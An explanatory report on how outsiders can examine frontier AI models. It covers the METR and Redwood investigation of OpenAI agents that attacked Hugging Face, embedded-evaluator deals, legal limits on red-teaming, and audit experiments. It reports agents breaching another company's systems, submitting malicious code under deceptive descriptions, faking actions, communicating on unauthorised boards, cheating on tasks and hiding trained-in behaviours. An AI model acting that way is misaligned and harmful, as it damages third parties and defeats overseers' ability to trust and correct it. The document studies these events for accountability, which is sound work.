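- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. The question was fair, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the question also steered the investigators towards an explanation that puts some of the blame on the test.

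The agreement excluded three topics METR had earlier suggested for investigations of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's own inquiry and planned fixes.

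OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. These excluded the unauthorised message boards that its agents had been using in training since May, and their continued attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The end date was easy to defend because Hugging Face had reported cutting the agents off that day, and the transcripts supported this. OpenAI said it chose the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store that the agents later used to communicate. The investigators could not check that claim because it was outside their scope.

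For everything outside the scope, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also says that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis, but METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication or check its claims. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not known about the breach until a week after it happened, which is easier to believe because it was damaging to disclose.

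### Too little time and a missing model

The original agreement gave the investigators two days. They worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, although roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for use of the message board.

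The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages, though many transcripts lacked a small part of an agent's activity.

The report would have been much weaker if the investigators had had only two days. Until the third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra time and data, but it could have ended the investigation after the first visit.

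About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it also prevented outsiders from rerunning the model under different conditions to see whether it would attack again.

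The investigators therefore depended on the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. To get through them, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had powered the other 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out. Using another company's model would have avoided this problem, but OpenAI would presumably have objected to sharing its transcripts with a rival.

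METR accepted no payment, which is its standard policy, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An academic with the same transcripts and an ordinary research budget could not have finished the analysis in that time.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

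OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they had marked in the text.

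They also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they explained that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This had affected some of their "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing more data.

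Investigators rarely admit this, and the report is unflattering. According to the report, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined the attack, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had faked. But the investigators did not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot know how the report would have differed if the investigators had not been thinking about being invited back.

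### The September promises

The Hugging Face investigation was a one-off. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its rivals did.

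Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories.

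Independent evaluation was one of four safety measures in the accord, but the signatories did not specify how the reviews should work, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. A company could therefore choose its own evaluator and require its own approval of the final report. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which gives outsiders no basis for a lawsuit.

In September, evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions: independent control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions address the main gaps in the accord, but they have no legal force either.

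### Bargaining over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

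The companies worried that an evaluator's report might reveal trade secrets, or that an evaluator might take what they had learned to a rival. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would make evaluations less useful. Employees may not speak freely about safety problems while a colleague is watching, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Bans on working for several companies would make comparisons harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents would act against their developers, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. METR could still assign separate people to each company, but they would have to be careful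 about sharing what they had learned.

Anthropic told Reuters that it was not accurate to say it had sought significant control in all of its talks. It said its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

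Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they cause an unusual problem here because a detail about how a company trains its models may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence that a model is dangerous.

### Three levels of trust at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of a model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

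NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. METR's level has the best terms.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
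| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The academic who doubts a developer's biological-weapons tests would want to do something very similar. But if SecureBio found the tests too easy, the public would learn this only if Anthropic approved the review. Anthropic let SecureBio publish a pilot review of its previous report, and has said it will consider giving the group more access and freedom to publish.

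Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty's work would include evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, but Anthropic said it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

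Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". Anthropic has a reasonable argument for not giving a new evaluator everything at first. But the right to approve reports matters most when the evaluator is new, because the public has no earlier work to judge its independence by.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's private reports

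METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months before its staff began working inside the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the risk report, including five passages removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

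In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

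They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, because the reviewers had started work before the October agreement. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. The public therefore learned that some of the withheld evidence was worrying but could not examine it.

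METR published two more assessments of Anthropic on 5 November, after a much deeper investigation in which it spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It found that scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outsider could have calculated a trend from released models, but could not have seen the internal models behind much of the acceleration.

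The access also showed how carefully Anthropic had worded its public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Staff thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

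METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they concealed.

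Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The roadmap argument is strong, because publishing the methods could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, since it was preparing to list its shares. Nobody outside the agreement can tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

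### Where permission works well

Cooperation can be faster than legal compulsion. METR and Redwood published their findings four weeks after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. The newspapers suing OpenAI have spent about two years arguing over its records, and California's attorney general says his subpoena produced little.

Companies also share more with people they trust. The investigators at OpenAI discussed the incident in some depth with nine of its researchers and read more than a thousand transcripts that the company said were unredacted. An opponent in a lawsuit would have needed a judge's help to get those interviews or transcripts.

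Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

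### When the developer would rather not

A developer that controls access chooses its reviewers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because of METR's links to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that auditor independence rules would probably disqualify METR if it were an accounting firm.

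METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, discloses its conflicts of interest and has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports. An evaluator with no connections to the industry might lack the expertise to do the work. But a company can still prefer a reviewer whose approach it already knows. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

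The academic cannot make a developer consider them, however good their work on biological weapons. The Midas Project is even less likely to be invited, since OpenAI has subpoenaed it. The companies' main reviews also deal with large-scale dangers such as misalignment, automated research and weapons, so the bereaved family is unlikely to learn from them how a chatbot responded to people in distress.

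Access that depends on permission is weakest on questions the developer doesn't want anyone to ask. Because of OpenAI's exclusions, METR and Redwood could not judge whether its safeguards had been adequate, one of the most important questions about the break-in. The researchers could disclose the exclusions, which helps, but they had no one to appeal to.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away, because the law gives them the power to examine it. Gyges argued in September that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. Anthropic has since given METR better terms, including the right to publish without approval, but METR still cannot stop a release or impose a penalty.

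If a developer broke its contract with an evaluator, the evaluator might be able to sue. A court would be more likely to award money than to order the developer to keep working with the evaluator, and evaluators that take no payment might struggle to prove a financial loss. Members of the public normally could not sue, because they are not parties to the contract. Declining to renew the contract would not be a breach.

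An evaluator that lost its access could still say so publicly. That would embarrass a company that had promised independent scrutiny, and the prospect might deter the company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. But once its access ended, the evaluator would have to work from the public version of the model.

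## Can researchers test public models without permission?

Researchers often test released chatbots without asking the company, which is much more likely to close their accounts than to sue them. In the United States, breaking a chatbot's terms of service is probably not a crime in itself, but it can be a breach of contract. Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a general law that protects good-faith AI testers from lawsuits or account bans.

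### What the terms of service forbid

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts a contract that the company wrote. The largest developers have used these contracts and the policies attached to them to ban much of what a safety tester does:

- OpenAI's terms of December 2024 told users not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations".
- Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited getting around a model's guardrails to obtain harmful output "without prior authorization".
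- Google's terms of May 2024 prohibited attempts to trick its models into breaking their rules, "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

Companies revise these documents often, so a researcher should keep a copy of the version in force on the day of the test.

The terms of use make no general exception for good motives. An academic testing whether a chatbot would help someone build a biological weapon has to ask it for that help, as a terrorist would. Consumer terms also commonly forbid automated questioning, which systematic tests need, although developers sell a separate interface that allows it.

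Tim Boucher, who works on online trust and safety, says a service banned him for research into harmful output. A ban can also disrupt a researcher's other work, which may depend on the same account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that terms of service suppress safety research by threatening researchers with bans or legal action.

Lawsuits are rare, but companies do use their terms against critics. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech, alleging that the group had broken X's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. OpenAI did not sue the New York Times over the prompts that made ChatGPT repeat the newspaper's articles, but it told the court hearing the newspaper's copyright suit that the Times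 had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products.

### When breaking the rules becomes a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer misuse, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and victims can sue them. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a researcher who asked a chatbot a question the terms forbid could go to prison.

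Courts have mostly rejected the view that breaking a website's terms of use is a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test job websites for race and gender discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. Almost four years after they sued, a federal judge in Washington held that this would not be a crime and dismissed the case because they no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

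The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer who was allowed to use a licence-plate database only for police work had searched it in return for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for an improper purpose is not enough.

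By this logic, the academic who asks a public chatbot about pathogens is using a part of the service that is open to them. But the Court did not decide whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

A researcher who opens a second account after a ban or written warning takes a much greater legal risk than one who only broke the terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. State laws can also be broader than the federal one.

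Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Officials can change that policy, and it does not stop a company from suing. It also covers only security research, which might not include testing a model for racial bias or for dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager.

British law is stricter. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no public-interest defence, although a minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at one for security researchers.

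### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute creates a separate risk. Congress added it in 1998, mainly to stop people copying films and music. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and a copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act. Copyright protects computer programs, and a chatbot is one, so a lawyer could argue that a safety filter is such a measure and that every test that gets past it violates the statute.

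Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses. An existing exemption covers good-faith research into the security of computer programs. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which looks for bias, discrimination and other harmful output. Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, listed measures that hindered researchers, including prompt filters, output limits and caps on each account's usage.

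Rights-holder groups opposed the request. According to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*, opponents called it too broad and said it rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, said the problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them.

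Perlmutter's reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, because an exemption lifts only section 1201 and a company could still close the researcher's account. The Office also said that common methods of AI testing do not by themselves violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, by HackerOne, which connects companies with independent security testers, says the ruling reduced the legal risk but fell short of the protection researchers wanted. A court could disagree with the Office, whereas an exemption would have settled the section 1201 question for three years.

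The next round is under way, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that officials have sorted the new requests into ten classes, but not what all ten cover. The Hacking Policy Council, which pressed for the AI exemption last time, lists no such petition in *What We Do*, its record of its 2026 work. If nobody requested an AI exemption by the 24 August deadline, researchers will have to wait for the round that ends in 2030 or persuade Congress to act sooner.

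The security exemption will probably be renewed, since the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repairs.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise to protect good-faith testers. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues set out the details in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which asked companies for two commitments.

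The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in the public interest and follow established practice for reporting flaws, which normally means telling the company first and giving it time to fix the problem. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to close these researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end the research by shutting off access.

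The hardest question is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had already promised researchers some legal protection, but kept that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues called this the most important thing to change. A company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to decide that the researcher acted in bad faith. For account bans, Longpre and colleagues suggested having an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

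Longpre and a larger group followed this in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report that identifies the model, describes the flaw, and explains how to reproduce it and who could be hurt. Developers would run programmes to receive reports of harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and would protect the people who send them. A central body would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in its competitors' models too.

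Without a shared system for reporting flaws in AI models, researchers improvise. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT could reveal passages from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a convention borrowed from software security. Someone without their connections might not have known whom to tell. In 2026, *FLARE-AI* still described efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents as fragmented. One public database collects reports of harm from the press and elsewhere, and another takes submissions from users.

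### Three objections from developers

A company has good reason to hesitate before promising not to ban people who try to break its safeguards, because it sees only their messages, and someone planning an attack can claim to be a researcher. Protecting everyone who made this claim would be dangerous, so the safe harbour proposals rely on vetting people in advance or reviewing what they did with the results. They would protect a biosecurity researcher who reported the flaw privately, but not someone who posted the chatbot's instructions online.

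The second concern is users' privacy, because a test can expose other people's data, as the 2023 discovery did. Security programmes usually address this by requiring researchers to use their own accounts, stop when they come across someone else's data and delete what they have collected. Those rules would also work for most chatbot tests.

Copying is a harder problem, because an automated monitor might mistake a large academic evaluation for distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Both involve sending many systematic questions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Few safety tests need anywhere near that many, so it would help if researchers registered their projects and agreed a limit on the number of questions. However,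 registering a project warns the company that a test is coming.

Brundage and colleagues want targeted safe harbours for auditors as well as researchers, provided they follow best practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible if the protected work caused harm.

### What companies and governments have promised

Developers have since preferred programmes that researchers must apply to join. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat GPT-5's biological safeguards across ten questions. It chose the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. An academic might well be accepted and get further than any ordinary user could, but the agreement would stop them from telling the public if the safeguards failed.

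In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise that companies can adopt to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not sue over it. It protects testers only at companies that adopt it. Anthropic's agreement with METR does not protect uninvited testers.

Governments have protected security research more often than AI research. In December 2025, Portugal changed its cybercrime law to exempt researchers who report flaws promptly and take no more data than they need. Belgium had already passed a similar law. These laws would cover research into a security flaw in an AI developer's servers, but probably not tests of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. They also do not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

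Some AI tests are illegal even with the developer's consent. Checking whether an image model can produce sexual images of children may mean creating them, which is a serious crime in most countries. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection groups to run these tests, but an unauthorised researcher would still commit an offence.

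Even a generous safe harbour would protect researchers only when they test models they can already reach. The academic could check how reliably the public chatbot refuses dangerous questions, which is an important part of what is in doubt about the developer's claims. They still couldn't use a "helpful-only" version to find out what the model knows, or see the company's own tests. The Raine family would gain even less, because ChatGPT no longer offers the model their son used.

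### Models anyone can download

Most of these problems disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Researchers can run the model on their own computers, ask it as many questions as their computing budget allows, study its internal activity and train it further. They don't need an account that someone could close, and they don't enter anyone else's computer, so computer-misuse law mostly doesn't apply. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 using weights it had downloaded, and did not need the company's cooperation.

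Some downloadable models still come with contractual restrictions. Meta attached a list of forbidden uses to its Llama models, while DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In practice, a developer would struggle to find out what a researcher had done with a downloaded copy.

Downloadable models let outsiders check a company's safety claims directly. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology, and that this version stayed below the company's "high" risk threshold. An outside researcher with enough computing power could attempt the same experiment. If the result differed, the researcher might not know why, because OpenAI did not publish everything it had used in the training.

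The weights come without the developer's test results, incident reports or training data. They also don't show how a company's own chatbot behaves, since the company may add filters and hidden instructions. EU law makes records scarcer by exempting developers of many free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office, unless the models pose systemic risk. These developers must still publish a summary of the training data.

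## How much access does a useful outside check need?

A right to examine an AI model is only as useful as the evidence it produces. Outsiders can answer some questions by querying the model enough times. Other questions require the company's records or access to the model's internals, and more queries cannot replace either.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, published experiments that measure how far this holds.

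### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues simulated an auditor by training a detector, a small neural network that receives information about a model and makes a judgement about it. The detector's access ranged from only the model's final answer to its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between question and answer). The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the detector, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times to reduce the effect of chance.

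| Question | Models audited | Queries | Detector size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups of people? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

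The classifiers sort each case into one of two groups, as a lender's software sorts applications into approvals and rejections.

### Queries matter most for measuring bias

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 15 percentage points. With detectors of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error in estimating this gap by 4 to 10 points. Larger detectors cut the error by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

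A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone, but needs many of them. Suppose a lender's model approves about half of each group and an auditor submits 50 applications from each. The estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points through chance alone. Reducing that error to one point would take about 5,000 applications per group. A cap on queries could therefore hinder this auditor more than a refusal to let them inspect the model's internals.

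### Queries fail when the developer swaps the answers

In the second audit, the auditor submits one case, and a hypothetical dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different case. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute cases on which the model reached the opposite decision with matching confidence, so the false answer looked plausible.

The detectors were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a score of 0.9 would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one nine times out of ten. Detectors that received only the model's decision scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the model's numerical confidence raised the average by 0.08, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. Using more than about 100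 queries per model made little difference.

This result matters whenever a company runs the tests and sends outsiders the answers. An auditor can avoid the problem by running the model on computers the company does not control, because the company then cannot swap anything.

### Lies, and where the exchange breaks down

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, an existing test set. Users had asked language models simple factual questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city, and the models sometimes had hidden instructions to deceive them. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

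The table gives the average score across the four models for the largest detectors.

| What the detector received | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

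Goyal and colleagues draw curves through the combinations of access and number of transcripts that perform equally well. An auditor who needs a score of 0.85 can reach it with 560 transcripts and the word probabilities, or with about three times as many transcripts (1,800) and only the text. For a score of 0.92, more transcripts no longer make up for less access. One hidden layer and 100 transcripts are enough, but 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer reach only 0.90.

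How well extra transcripts make up for not seeing a hidden layer also depends on the model. For Mistral's model, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored slightly better (0.86) than 100 with a hidden layer (0.85). For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.88, while 100 with a hidden layer scored 0.98. A fixed legal rule about access could easily provide more than enough for checking one model and too little to be useful for another.

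Almost all the benefit came from the first hidden layer, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. For this kind of question, a judge or regulator could order a company to disclose the activity of one layer instead of the whole model. Such an order would be wrong for detecting swapped answers, because the layer nearest the input also helped with that task.

### Limits of the experiments

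The classifiers took only five numbers as input, so they are weak evidence about how to audit a frontier model for bias. The lie detectors were tested on much larger models, but their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, even with full access and 3,000 transcripts. One such kind was choosing wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, where the detectors for two of the three models did no better than guessing. With access to hidden layers, more transcripts made these scores slightly worse on average. A court should therefore be wary of an expert who cites a lie detector's 99% accuracy on the kinds of lies it was trained on.

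The researchers also knew which replies were lies, which a real auditor would have to find out first. The transcripts covered fewer than 500 statements, and more varied ones might have narrowed the gap between using text and using the model's internals.

The results depend on the detectors the researchers tried, so a better method might need less access. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035, which suggests that computing power matters little for detecting lies. But detector size is a narrow measure of computing power, and it leaves out what METR needed to get through OpenAI's transcripts.

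### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on queries alone. A language model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs, so an auditor can find a flaw by querying the model but cannot rule one out. Queries also do not let an auditor test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

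One example is a model that may pander to users' politics. An auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but thousands of similar answers would not rule out pandering in some other conversation. Showing that the model's internal activity did not distinguish the two kinds of user would be much stronger evidence that it does not pander.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, methods and internal test results. This information can help auditors decide where to look for problems. For example, if an auditor learned that the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, the auditor would know which biases to test for.

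Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system. They point out that queries give direct evidence about the system, work whatever its internal design, and reveal fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access would. This is compatible with the position that a rigorous audit needs more than queries.

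The evidence that outside checks benefit from access to a model's internals is mixed. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much the weights contributed.

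*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger comparison, using 56 versions of an open language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version and could make ten guesses. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best query-based tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some versions, but none did as well as the best query-based ones.

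One reason was that the agent often failed to use the evidence. In one case, a tool found internal signs related to programming tests, which suggested that the model cheated on them, but the agent still asked general questions about code and puzzles. Human experts might have done better, and the agent used a fairly small model. The successful query-based tools also needed controls over the conversation that ordinary chatbot accounts don't offer, so the study does not show that access to the public version of a model is enough.

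Some kinds of query access are more useful than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models that researchers had deliberately biased. Audits without access to internals succeeded much more often when the bias was stated in the model's visible reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Companies often show customers only a summary of that reasoning, so the full text would be worth requesting.

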